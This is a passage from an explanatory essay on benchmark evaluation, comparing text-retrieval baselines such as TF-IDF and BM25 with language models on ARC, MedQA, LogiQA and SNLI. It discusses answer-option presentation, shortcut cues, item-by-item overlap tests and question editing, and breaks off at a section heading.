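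Arkios did much better than the three older models despite training on far less text. *Arkios* attributes part of the difference to its training data, which was mostly educational web pages and so resembled ARC's questions. A language model's score can therefore depend on its training text, much as a search program's score depends on its corpus.

The strongest models score far higher than text search. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 language models on 1,000 items drawn at random from ARC's test data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.1%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 98.0%. The lowest score was 80.0%, from Command R7B, a small Cohere model. The newest model tested dates from December 2025, but later ones have very little room to improve on the top scores.

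The paper does not specify how many of the 1,000 items came from each ARC set. If the sample resembles the whole test collection, text search would answer about 49% of the items correctly. A model that scores 98% must have correctly answered at least 96% of the items that text search missed, even if all its errors were on those items. Simple word matching can't account for that, though the model may have remembered the facts or the questions instead of reasoning.

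### When a strong model looks weak

A baseline can also beat a capable model because the researchers ran the model badly. One common cause is how they present the options. Many evaluations, including one of the replacements for WMDP, score each option separately. Others list all the options together in the prompt, and the model answers with a letter.

*In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) found that whether a model is given the answer options separately or together can matter more than the choice of model. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on ARC's Challenge set when it was given the options separately and 93% when it was given them together. Mistral 7B's score rose from 54.1% to 74.6% with the same change.

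Some questions make little sense when a model sees only one option at a time. One asks which option probably has the greatest mass, and "puppy" is right if the others are a chicken and a lizard but wrong if they include a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to estimate that 21% of the Easy set and 31% of the Challenge set need this kind of comparison.

A retrieval baseline also scores each option separately, so it has the same handicap. But a language model can compare options if it sees them together, and an evaluation that prevents this does not measure what the model can do. The scores in *Arkios* include a correction for option length, which is used when options are scored one at a time, so those models might have done better if they had seen all the options. The drawback of showing the options together is that a model can also use giveaways in the wording. Borchmann accepts this drawback and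 still recommends showing them together for most multiple-choice tests.

The wording of the instructions can also affect a model's score. In *Check The Scoreboard*, Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.5% on the ARC items with the standard prompt and 76.8% after the researchers rephrased it. Most of the other models' scores hardly changed.

Some published scores are so low that they are hard to believe. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, scored 87.8% on 500 Challenge items when asked to reason step by step. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model trained to reason, scored between 24.6% and 27.4% on the same items with three prompts, which is no better than guessing.

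A reasoning model probably knows some school science, and the timings suggest another explanation for the near-chance score. A smaller version, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, also scored near chance, and its average time per item was between 4.05 and 4.06 seconds with all three prompts. Such uniform times would be expected if nearly every response hit a length limit before the model gave an answer. Reading a few of the responses would show whether this happened. A retrieval baseline that scored 35% would have beaten both Phi models on a test like this, but the comparison would have been worthless.

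Before reporting that a baseline matches a model, an evaluator should show the model all the answer options, try at least two prompts, and read some of its incorrect responses.

### Recent wins

No result published in 2025 or 2026 appears to show TF-IDF or BM25 matching a frontier model on a multiple-choice benchmark. The closest case is a word-counting method that performs as well as a language model on medical questions. The section on testing whether a model relies on the same cues covers this case.

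The clearest recent case of word matching beating embedding models is in patent search, where the task is to find a passage rather than choose an option. *FormBench* scores each system from 0 to 1, with more credit when the right passage is near the top of the first ten results. BM25, a word-matching method, scored 0.375 on the main collection. The best embedding model without special training on patents scored 0.232, and four commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Voyage all scored below 0.01.

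BM25 had an advantage here because the queries came from the passages themselves and the embedding models were not adapted to patents. The commercial models also scored surprisingly close to zero. The paper concludes that general-purpose capacity does not help on this task, but a fault in how the models were run might also explain their scores. The comparison included no frontier language models, so it doesn't show how one would do.

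In *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), the task was to read a text and decide which of three questions it had been written to answer. A classifier trained on TF-IDF features got an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.35, only slightly above the 0.33 or so expected from guessing. The classifier learned from word weights instead of searching a corpus, so it isn't a retrieval baseline, but its score shows that a multiple-choice format alone doesn't make a task easy for word counting.

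The lack of recent wins for retrieval baselines is only weak evidence that benchmarks have improved, because researchers may not be running the comparison. *Check The Scoreboard*, for example, compares 31 language models on three multiple-choice benchmarks but includes no text-search baseline.

### Knowledge or reasoning

An item can still be useful when the baseline scores high on it. One of HEAD-QA's pharmacology questions asks which antibiotic is the treatment of choice for meningitis caused by a particular bacterium. A medical reference book would state the answer outright, so a search with the right corpus could find it. But pharmacists need to know the answer, and the question is still a good test of knowledge for anyone who has to answer from memory, including a language model without a search engine.

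When the baseline does as well as the models, a right answer doesn't demonstrate reasoning. HEAD-QA's subtitle describes it as a dataset for complex reasoning, but the antibiotic question doesn't fit that description well. If the model can search the web while it answers, the question isn't much of a test of memory either, and mostly measures whether the model can look things up.

Researchers still disagree about what ARC measures. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists the Challenge set as a "Reasoning-Intensive Benchmark". *Check The Scoreboard*, published three months later, describes ARC as a test of grade-school scientific knowledge and common sense. The reasoning label is easier to defend for the Challenge set than for the Easy set, because the Easy set consists of items that at least one word-based solver could answer.

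Some would object that the distinction is false, because recalling the right fact is part of reasoning. Someone solving a problem has to work out which of the things they know are relevant, and this can be the hardest step. In one question that Aristo got wrong, deciding what to look up already takes some reasoning. The question asks for a difference between an eagle and a pelican, and the answer is how they catch food. The corpus had no sentence comparing the two birds, so the search returned a jumble of unhelpful facts. Clark and colleagues point out that a solver would have to recognize that the question calls for a comparison, look up each bird separately, and then compare them.

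Other work also supports this view. In their 2018 sample of Challenge questions, Clark and colleagues counted "linguistic matching" as a type of reasoning. Their example asks for the best description of a mineral, and the answer is a natural substance that makes up rocks. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* criticizes the 2018 categories for lacking clear definitions and proposes its own. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the unrelated ARC-AGI benchmark of abstract puzzles, concludes that AI systems' reasoning is still "fundamentally constrained by knowledge coverage". If so, testing what a model knows also gives some evidence of where it can reason.

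The objection is convincing for the eagle and the pelican but much less so for the barometer. The barometer stem names the instrument, and that name is enough to find the sentence that answers the question. A retrieval baseline is useful here because it identifies items like this one, where the question's wording lets a solver find the right fact without judging relevance.

Many items fall somewhere between testing knowledge and testing reasoning. Another question that Aristo got wrong asks how long the Moon takes to go around the Earth, with options of 7, 30, 90 and 365 days. The search found several sentences giving the time as 27.3 days, but Aristo chose 365. The solver also had to see that 27.3 is about 30. That takes very little reasoning, so a benchmark made up of such items would mostly test knowledge.

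## When the baseline scores near chance

A retrieval baseline that scores near chance shows that one program, searching one corpus, could not pick the right options by matching words. The benchmark may still have shortcuts that other methods can find. For example, the search through Ukrainian law did badly on the judges' exam, even though a language model could guess many of the answers from the options alone.

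A near-chance total can also hide items that the search solves. Suppose the search finds the answer to a fifth of the items in a four-option benchmark. On the rest, distractors usually match the corpus better than the correct option does, so the search gets only one item in 16 right. Its total is then 20% + 80% × 6.25% = 25%, the same as chance. Reading the saved sentences for the items it got right shows whether they contain the answer or only happened to match the correct option.

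### A giveaway that partial tests cannot detect

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets that pass a common check for shortcuts despite containing an obvious one. They started from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To look for shortcuts, researchers often train a model on the hypotheses alone, much as a choices-only test leaves out the question stem.

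For their first dataset, Feng and colleagues made three copies of each pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A model given only the hypothesis can't beat chance, which is one in three, because the same sentence has three different answers. If the model is also given the premise, it can get every pair right by copying it.

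Anyone who also tested the premises alone would notice this, so the second dataset splits the giveaway between the two sentences. Each premise contains one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis contains B, D or F. The combination determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
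| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains all three labels, so one code word alone gives no information about the answer. In the most extreme version, these nine combinations are the whole dataset. A model given only one half of each pair scores at chance, but a model given both can memorize the table and score 100% without understanding any language.

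A multiple-choice item can give away its answer through grammar, as when the stem ends in "an" and only one option begins with a vowel. A choices-only test misses this clue because the "an" is in the stem, and a retrieval baseline that ignores stop words misses it too. A language model that reads the whole item can use it.

### Cues in items labeled "hard"

Feng and colleagues then looked for hidden patterns in the real SNLI. Their classifier, based on the language model BERT, got 88.28% right with both sentences and 70.10% with only the hypothesis. Researchers had been calling pairs "hard" if a hypothesis-only model got them wrong, because they assumed that solving those pairs requires understanding both sentences.

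When the researchers also gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its score rose 4.5 points to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. In one of those pairs, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is that he is crying. The model wrongly chose entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly chose contradiction when "camera" was added. The most similar training examples included other children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses about crying.

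A model that relied on "camera" would probably choose contradiction even if the premise described a boy crying in front of a camera, although the word is arguably real evidence, since people tend to smile at cameras.

This result is narrower than the one from the artificial datasets. The hypothesis-only model scored far above chance on SNLI, which was already evidence that the dataset contained cues. The experiment shows that the items left after removing those a simple solver answers correctly can still contain cues. The same could be true of ARC's Challenge set.

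SWAG, a benchmark about everyday situations, uses wrong answers chosen because they fooled a group of simple classifiers, including some that saw only part of each item. BERT then solved the benchmark easily when it saw the full items. This result alone doesn't show whether BERT understood the situations better or found cues that the classifiers had missed.

### When the search misses what the corpus contains

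A low score can also result from the search method. Text search scored below chance on the ARC Challenge set, partly because of how the researchers selected the questions. Yet the ARC Corpus seems to mention something relevant to about 95% of them, an estimate Clark and colleagues based on an informal check of a sample whose size they do not give.

Word matching can fail even when the corpus contains a useful sentence, as one of their examples shows. The question is what happens to a rocket's mass and weight once it escapes Earth's gravity. The corpus includes a sentence explaining that a person who went to the Moon would change in weight but not in mass. Someone who read that sentence could easily answer the question.

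The search can't distinguish the correct option, "The mass will stay the same, but the weight will change," from one distractor, "The mass will change, but the weight will stay the same." The two contain exactly the same words, and TF-IDF and BM25 ignore word order, so they tie whatever the corpus contains. The solver can therefore earn at most half a point on this question.

#### Better matching and better queries in 2018

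Within months of ARC's release, Yadav, Sharp and Surdeanu tried to get better results from the same corpus in *Sanity Check* (2018) by matching similar words as well as identical ones. For each option, their program retrieves several texts and uses embeddings to compare every word of the question and option with the words of each text. It finds the closest match for each word, multiplies the similarity by the word's IDF, and adds up the results.

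In *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge*, Musa, Wang and colleagues (2018) changed the queries instead. They trained a program to keep only the important words of each question, using questions in which people had rated every word. A neural network then judged whether the retrieved sentences supported each option.

The last column of the table combines the two test sets, weighted by their number of items.

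| System | Easy | Challenge | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search, with updated figures from its creators | 59.99% | 23.98% | 48.1% |
| Text search, rebuilt by Yadav and colleagues | 49.01% | 23.74% | 40.7% |
| Similar-word matching (Yadav and colleagues) | 58.36% | 26.56% | 47.9% |
| Rewritten queries and a neural network (Musa and colleagues) | 52.22% | 33.20% | 45.9% |

Similar-word matching beat the rebuilt search by seven points overall but did no better than the original search. Its Challenge score is within the range expected from guessing. But Yadav and colleagues used it to raise the score on another set of 800 eighth-grade science questions from 39.75% with BM25 to 47.00%.

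The two versions of text search score 11 points apart on the Easy set, although both are meant to be the same method. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the original may have included steps, such as filtering out long sentences, that an earlier description didn't mention. On a new benchmark with no published score, nobody would have noticed the difference. Before trusting a low score, an evaluator should therefore run the same program on ARC's Easy set with the ARC Corpus. If the program scores far below 60% there, it probably needs fixing.

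Musa and colleagues' system scored well above chance on the Challenge set, so the corpus did contain usable evidence for some of those items. Most of the improvement came from changing how the system chose its evidence. Their neural network scored 25.12% with the original questions and the 2018 rule, which kept the eight best sentences across all the options. Keeping the two best sentences for each option, so that sentences supporting distractors could not displace those supporting the right answer, raised this to 31.61%. Rewriting the queries added another 1.6 points.

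Query rewriting has since become more powerful. Su, Yen and colleagues (2024) introduced *BRIGHT*, a benchmark of searches for which matching keywords or general meaning is often not enough. They report that explicit reasoning about the query improved retrieval by up to 12.2 points, and that giving a model the documents from the best search improved its answers by more than 6.6 points.

### What a model gains from retrieved text

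In more recent work, a language model reads the retrieved text before answering. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CompactDS, a searchable collection of web pages, textbooks, academic papers and other text. Adding passages from this collection to the prompt raised accuracy by 34% on MMLU-Pro and 26% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search.

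These gains are relative, so they look larger than the change in score. Lyu and colleagues give the underlying figures in a July 2025 version of the paper, where the gains were 33% and 14%. Llama 3.1 8B went from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU-Pro, a rise of 13.3 points. On GPQA it started at 29.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A relative gain of 26% from there would be just under eight points, and the model would still get most questions wrong.

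Passages from a Wikipedia collection that is standard in this kind of research raised the MMLU-Pro score by only 2.1 points, while passages from educational texts raised it by 7.6. Someone who had searched only Wikipedia might have concluded that retrieval hardly helps on this benchmark.

Leaked questions can also inflate the gain. When Lyu and colleagues used Google instead of their own collection, the retrieved text raised the MMLU-Pro score by 6.6 points. The gain fell to 3.0 points after they removed every paragraph that shared a run of 13 words with the question. Their filter for CompactDS was looser and removed a paragraph only if more than 70% of the 13-word runs in the paragraph and the question, taken together, appeared in both. A paragraph that contained a whole question and a solution of the same length would share only about half its runs with the question, so the filter would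 keep it.

#### Whether the gains count against a reasoning test

If retrieved text helps a model on a benchmark presented as a test of reasoning, some of the model's errors were probably due to missing knowledge. But the gain doesn't show that the answers can be found by matching words. CompactDS searches with embeddings, and the model still has to work out what the passages imply.

Retrieved passages can vary a lot in how much they help a model. One MMLU-Pro question asks which task is unsuitable for a hash table, a data structure for looking up single entries quickly. The best passage states that hash tables are a poor choice for finding all the entries within a range, so the question mostly tests reading for a model that has the passage.

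One GPQA question is about the proportion of hydrogen atoms in a particular energy state in the atmosphere of Sirius. One search found a worked solution to a similar problem about a different energy state. The model could copy the method but would have to redo the calculation, which is easier than working out the method without help but still takes some reasoning.

The size of the gain also depends on the model. The larger Llama 3.3 70B improved by 7.6 points on MMLU-Pro, but with the passages it did slightly worse in all three GPQA subjects. The questions were the same, so the gain can't measure the benchmark alone. Running a plain retrieval baseline over the same passages would help separate lookup from reasoning, because the baseline can't adapt a worked solution.

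### Claims that a low score can support

A low score is useful evidence for a narrow claim. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of 8,678 logic questions from China's civil service exam, translated into English. Each question comes with a short passage and four options. Picking the option that shared the most words with the text gave the right answer 28.37% of the time. A second rule, which used TF-IDF-style weights, scored 22.51%.

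The test set has 867 items, so about 95% of random guessers would score between 22.1% and 27.9%. The simple overlap rule scores slightly above that range, but it scored only 25.74% on the Chinese version, so any cue is weak and may come from the translation. The result supports the claim that always picking the option with the most shared words scores little better than guessing on LogiQA. A model that scored 80% could not be relying on that rule, but it could still be using other cues, so the result doesn't establish that the items require logic.

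A near-chance baseline score also doesn't show that models avoid matching words. Liu and colleagues found that every model they tested picked the option with the most shared words more often than that option was right. RoBERTa, the best of them, picked it on 32.08% of the items, and another neural network did so on 40.74%. One passage defines children's products as things intended for children aged 12 or under to play with or use. RoBERTa chose "Bumper cars in the amusement park children love to play" over comic books for "kids around 10 years old". The option it chose repeats "children" and "play" from the passage, so matching words leads to the wrong answer on this item.

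Liu and colleagues also tested RoBERTa without the passage, and its score fell from 35.31% to 28.92%. They took this as a sign that the benchmark has little bias. That is fair in absolute terms, since 28.92% is only about four points above chance. But RoBERTa scored only about ten points above chance with the passage, so nearly 40% of that margin remained when the passage was removed.

#### How often BM25 ranks the right passage first

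Researchers can also check the search directly by measuring how often it ranks the right passage first. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) did this with BM25 in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, which compared ways of dividing documents for search. They wanted to check that simple word matching was not enough to answer their questions. BM25 ranked the right passage first for 36.3% of 951 questions about Wikipedia articles and 22.7% of 4,303 questions about research papers. They concluded that the Wikipedia test was "not trivially lexical".

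That wording is suitably modest. The search was choosing among thousands of passages, so a random pick would almost never be right, and shared words clearly helped, even though these scores may look close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. The figures support the claim that BM25 alone fails to put the right passage first for most of the questions.

The Wikipedia figure is also low partly because the researchers deliberately made word matching harder. A language model wrote the questions from the passages, and the researchers rejected any question that shared four consecutive words with its passage or was too similar to it overall. They then had each question reworded and checked it again. This approach is sensible, but the result is weak evidence of how people word their questions.

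The questions about research papers came from real readers, so their wording is more natural. But each reader asked about one particular paper, while the search covered more than 1,500. A question that doesn't identify its paper is hard for any search. The embedding-based searches also scored about a third as high on the papers as on Wikipedia, which suggests that a lack of shared words was not the only problem.

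The same measure can help explain a near-chance score. For a sample of perhaps 50 items, a person searches the corpus for a passage that answers the question, rewording the search as often as necessary. The evaluator then checks where the baseline's own query for the right option ranks that passage. If the person finds no passage for most items, the corpus is probably unsuitable or doesn't state the answers. If the passages exist but rank low, the problem is in the search. If they rank near the top and the baseline still picks distractors, the problem is in how it compares the options, as with the two identically worded options in the rocket question.

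## Testing whether a model relies on the same cues

Two solvers that each answer half of a benchmark's items correctly may have solved the same items or entirely different ones. So a model with the same score as the retrieval baseline may work in a completely different way, and a model that scores 30 points higher may still rely on word matching for some of its answers.

Several tests give better evidence than total scores. The quickest compares two files of saved answers and takes minutes. The one that takes the most work is rewriting questions by hand so that their answers change.

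### Comparing answers item by item

The clearest recent case of equal totals is a word-counting method for medical diagnosis. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, took 719 questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis, with five options. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, reads the description without the options and lists five clinical concepts of up to four words each, such as "double vision". It also marks any concept that the description rules out, and the program ignores those.
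2. The program searches a very large corpus. It counts how often each candidate diagnosis occurs, and how often it occurs within 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each concept.
3. The program turns the counts into a score for each diagnosis and picks the highest.

The score for a diagnosis *d* with *k* concepts *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>k</sub> is:

$$S(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\big(C(d,x_i)+0.001\big) - (k-1)\log\big(C(d)+0.001\big)$$

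Here *C*(*d*) is the number of times the diagnosis occurs, and *C*(*d*, *x*<sub>i</sub>) is the number of times it occurs near the concept. This is a form of naive Bayes, a statistical method that treats each symptom as a separate piece of evidence. A diagnosis scores well if a large share of its mentions are near the patient's symptoms, and common diagnoses get a small bonus. The 0.001 avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

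In one question, a woman has double vision, a drooping eyelid and trouble climbing stairs, and her symptoms get worse after exercise. The right answer is myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The table gives the counts for "double vision" and the final score, which uses all five concepts.

| Diagnosis | Mentions | Near "double vision" | Share | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
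| Myasthenia gravis | 172,022 | 5,363 | 3.1% | −25.7 |
| Polymyositis | 58,044 | 225 | 0.4% | −30.2 |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 88,262 | 815 | 0.9% | −30.5 |
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | 337,568 | 654 | 0.2% | −34.9 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 1,590,018 | 10,611 | 0.7% | −36.4 |

Multiple sclerosis appears near "double vision" twice as often as myasthenia gravis does, but people write about multiple sclerosis nine times as often, so a much smaller share of its mentions are near "double vision".

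The counting resembles the PMI solver, but here a language model chooses and rewords the concepts from the question. The question describes "weakness when trying to brush her hair", and GPT-4o turned this into "muscle weakness", which is far more common in medical writing. GPT-4o was also told to pick the most informative concepts, which takes some medical knowledge. When Jia and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-32B, a weaker model, accuracy fell from 46.7% to 44.0%. The loss is small, but Qwen is also a capable model, so the method might do much worse with a plain list of the words in the question.

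The 46.7% comes from counts in Dolma, the corpus used to train OLMo 7B. OLMo scored 44.1% on the same questions, and chance is 20%. Jia and colleagues also ran the method on RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA 65B's training data. The method scored 44.5%, and LLaMA scored 47.0%. Neither model's score differs significantly from the method's on a paired test.

#### The overlap in right answers

The next table shows how often the word count and OLMo were right on the same questions.

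| | OLMo right | OLMo wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Word count right** | 24.8% | 21.9% |
| **Word count wrong** | 19.3% | 34.0% |

If the two were unrelated, both would be right on 46.7% × 44.1%, or 20.6%, of the questions. The actual figure is a little higher. To turn the difference into a correlation, the evaluator divides it by the largest spread that the two scores allow:

$$\phi = \frac{0.248 - 0.206}{\sqrt{0.467 \times 0.533 \times 0.441 \times 0.559}} = 0.17$$

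A correlation of 0 means the two sets of right answers are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. A correlation of 0.17 across 719 questions is too large to be luck, but it is weak.

Two solvers with the same knowledge would not have a correlation of 1, because each would also guess some answers correctly. Suppose the word count finds the answer to 33% of the questions, OLMo finds the answer to 30%, all of them among that 33%, and both guess on the rest. Their total scores would match the real ones. About 33% of the questions would have right answers from both, and the correlation would be 0.52. The real correlation is a third of that, so OLMo's right answers mostly do not follow the word counts.

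Wrong answers can also help test whether a model relies on the same cues. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong, so two accurate models don't look alike just because both are usually right. The word count and OLMo chose the same option on 38.3% of the questions. Both were right on 24.8% of all questions, and they shared a wrong answer on 13.5%. That 13.5% is 40% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the 25% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random.

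The TF-IDF baseline and the model tend to pick the same distractors, but word association is only one possible reason. A distractor may also be the disease most similar to the correct answer, in which case it would tempt a medical student too.

Another check is to combine the two solvers, because combining two copies of the same method would not raise the score. Jia and colleagues kept the language model's answer if it was among the word count's top three options, and otherwise used the top option. This scored 50.8% with LLaMA, significantly better than either solver alone, and 47.3% with OLMo, where the gain was not significant. Khashabi and colleagues had a similar result in 2016. Their combination of text search, PMI and their table-based reasoner, TableILP, scored 69.0%, compared with 61.5% for the best of the three alone.

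#### Newer models

LLaMA 65B dates from 2023 and this version of OLMo from 2024, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that neither is state of the art. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models released between July 2024 and July 2026 on MedQA's 1,273 test questions. Scores ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%, with GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus tied for first. The comparison is rough because these questions are different and have four options. But if the word count got half of them right, a model that scores 94.7% must have answered at least 89% of the other half correctly.

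Because the model gets nearly everything right, the overlap between its right answers and the baseline's is weak evidence that it relies on the same cues. Its errors are more useful. An evaluator can count how often the model's wrong answers were options that the baseline also preferred.

### Splitting the items by the baseline's result

The same saved answers show a model's accuracy on the items the baseline solves and on those it misses. By the figures above, OLMo correctly answered 53% of the questions the word count solved and 36% of the rest. TableILP's accuracy was about 23 points lower on the items text search missed. With the PMI solver as the baseline, the drop was smaller, from about 66% to 54%.

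Such a drop does not measure how much the model relies on the baseline's cue, because the items that a search solves are often easier in general. A solver that never matched words would probably show a drop too. If thousands of web pages connect drooping eyelids with myasthenia gravis, a search will find the connection easily, and students and language models will also have had more chances to learn it.

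Some exam boards publish the share of candidates who answered each question correctly, which can be used to account for difficulty. If candidates score 15 points lower on the items the baseline misses than on those it gets right, and the model scores 17 points lower, difficulty explains most of the model's drop. If candidates do equally well on both sets of items, reliance on the cue becomes more likely.

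The absence of a drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than a drop. If a model does just as well on questions where word matching picks a distractor as on the other questions, it can't be relying much on word matching, unless its scores are so close to 100% that there is no room for a difference.

Jia and colleagues include a split that avoids some of the difficulty problem. They sorted the questions by how strongly the counts favored one diagnosis, whether or not it was the right one:

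| | Word count | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| 197 questions where the counts strongly favored one option | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| The other 522 questions | 42.0% | 45.4% |

If OLMo relied on the same associations, it should have done better on the questions where they were clearest. It did five points worse on those questions, and LLaMA did about four points better on the questions where its own counts were clearest, but both differences could be due to chance.

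The result can depend heavily on how the evaluator splits the items. In BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues found that models were much more accurate on items they could also answer from the options alone. But accuracy was slightly lower on items flagged by the inferred-question test, which leaves out cases where the model worked out the missing question, than on the other items. The first split probably selects items on subjects the models know well.

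#### A split for memorized questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for memorization by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each attempt matched the original. The strongest models succeeded on about one question in four. The researchers then compared each model's ordinary accuracy on the questions it could reconstruct with its accuracy on those it could not.

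Accuracy held up on the questions that the models could not reconstruct, which is some evidence that the scores do not depend on having seen those questions before. The researchers point out that a model may recognize a question it can't reproduce, so this isn't proof. The split also doesn't test for word matching. "Speed, pressure, humidity, temperature" may not be enough to reconstruct the barometer question, but the word "barometer" in the question still gives the answer away.

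### Changing the answer options

Both previous tests look for patterns in answers to fixed questions, so differences in difficulty between questions can always affect the results. Changing a question and asking it again gives more direct evidence, because it compares each question with its original version.

Khashabi and colleagues replaced the distractors with words from web searches. They took the text snippets from the top 2,000 results for each question, removed stop words and words from the question, and used the 30 most frequent remaining words as wrong options, three at a time, to make ten new versions of each of the 108 questions. In a sample of these versions, only 3% had a new option that could also count as correct.

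| Solver | Original score | Points lost | New score | Share of the lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 70.7% | 13.8 | 56.9% | 30% |
| PMI | 73.6% | 24.4 | 49.2% | 50% |
| TableILP | 85.0% | 10.5 | 74.5% | 18% |

With the new distractors, the PMI solver lost half of its lead over random guessing. TableILP, which had scored about the same as PMI on the test items, was much less sensitive to the change.

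The comparison between TableILP and text search is less certain because their losses differ by only 3.3 points and there were only 108 original questions. TableILP's creators had also used the development questions when designing its tables, which helps explain why it scored 85.0% on them and 61.5% on the test. TableILP might be less robust on unfamiliar questions.

The same distractors would be too easy for a current language model. In the item about New York's longest day, for example, the model could pick the only option that is a month. A more useful test would use distractors of the same type as the answer that the baseline scores highly, such as other months that often appear in sentences about daylight in New York.

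#### Irrelevant distractors

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) ran a related test on frontier models. It used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and replaced one to four distractors with options from unrelated questions. All of the models became less accurate after the replacements when they saw only the text, without each question's image.

Irrelevant options are not always easier to reject, because the text may ask only for the diagnosis, and then nothing in it rules out an unrelated disease. The original distractors must have helped the models guess, perhaps because they resembled the right answer or because the models had learned which options go with which questions. The paper favors the second explanation and calls the behavior "not unreasonable" when there is so little text. The test shows that the models used the set of options, but not whether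 they remembered the questions or picked up on cues in the wording.

#### No options at all

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options and asked the models to write their own answers, which Claude Sonnet 5 compared with the answer key. Average accuracy over the 14 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine, had the largest drops.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the fall. With four options, a model that could answer 76% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 82%, so roughly 25 points remain. Some of these may come from cues in the options. But options also help in legitimate ways, by prompting a model to recall a disease or letting it rule out the three wrong answers, and some questions have no single right answer without them. The 25 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of shortcuts in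 the options than to a measurement of it.

An evaluator can also write questions that nobody could answer from knowledge. Jia and colleagues cite a study by Griot and colleagues that tested language models and physicians on a benchmark about an invented organ, the Glianorex. The models scored 64% and the physicians 27%. Because the organ doesn't exist, the models must have found cues in the questions or options.

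### Labeling what each item requires

If a model reasons, its advantage over word matching should be largest on the items that need reasoning. Checking this requires labeling the items, which is slow. Jansen and colleagues labeled 212 of their 432 elementary science questions. For each one, they wrote an explanation of why the answer is right, averaging four sentences, and marked which of 21 types of knowledge the explanation used.

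They then compared a TF-IDF solver with two inference programs, TableILP and STITCH. The TF-IDF solver, which used cosine similarity and a trained ranking step, scored 39% when it searched study guides and 43% when it searched the text of the tables that the inference programs used. TableILP scored 54% and STITCH 56%. Better-suited text therefore added only about four points, and the rest of the inference programs' lead came from how they used the facts.

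The next table uses a simpler set of labels, with one per question. It leaves out a category with only four questions.

| What the question needs | Questions | TF-IDF, same tables | TableILP | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 27 | 63% | 59% | 63% |
| Properties of objects | 19 | 32% | 53% | 53% |
| Recognizing examples | 40 | 48% | 70% | 58% |
| Causes | 30 | 40% | 60% | 53% |
| Processes | 26 | 48% | 36% | 64% |
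| Models of a specific domain | 66 | 32% | 43% | 53% |

Inference didn't improve scores on definition questions, where one sentence usually contains the answer, but both programs gained at least ten points on questions about examples and causes. Jansen and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from questions requiring complex inference.

This is true, but partly because they classed about three-quarters of the questions that way. The inference programs led TF-IDF by roughly 8 to 10 points on the 50 questions classed as retrieval, and by 12 to 16 on the other 162. The difference is in the expected direction but small for so few questions. Much of the gain on retrieval questions came from those about properties of objects, where the programs got about four more right than TF-IDF did.

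#### Labels in medical benchmarks

More recent work often labels items by simpler methods. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to separate questions that mostly need knowledge from those that mostly need reasoning. According to Jia and colleagues, the classifier put 67.2% of the questions from 11 biomedical benchmarks in the knowledge group, and models did worse on the reasoning questions.

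*MediQAl* (2025), a collection of French medical questions, labels each question as testing understanding or reasoning. Reasoning models outperformed their ordinary counterparts by a wider margin on the reasoning questions, which resembles the pattern in Jansen's results. But nearly every model did worse on those questions, so there was also more room to improve.

Exam sections can serve as labels for how much reasoning a question needs. The first step of the US medical licensing exam emphasizes basic science, and the later steps emphasize clinical reasoning. Jia and colleagues' word-counting method answered 51.2% of the first-step questions correctly and 44.3% of the others. The gap is not quite significant, and in one version of the method, which used RedPajama and any number of concepts, accuracy was slightly higher on the later steps. Questions meant to need more reasoning were nearly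 as easy for word counting as the rest, so labels based on examiners' intent are a poor substitute for running the baseline.

### Editing a question so that its answer changes

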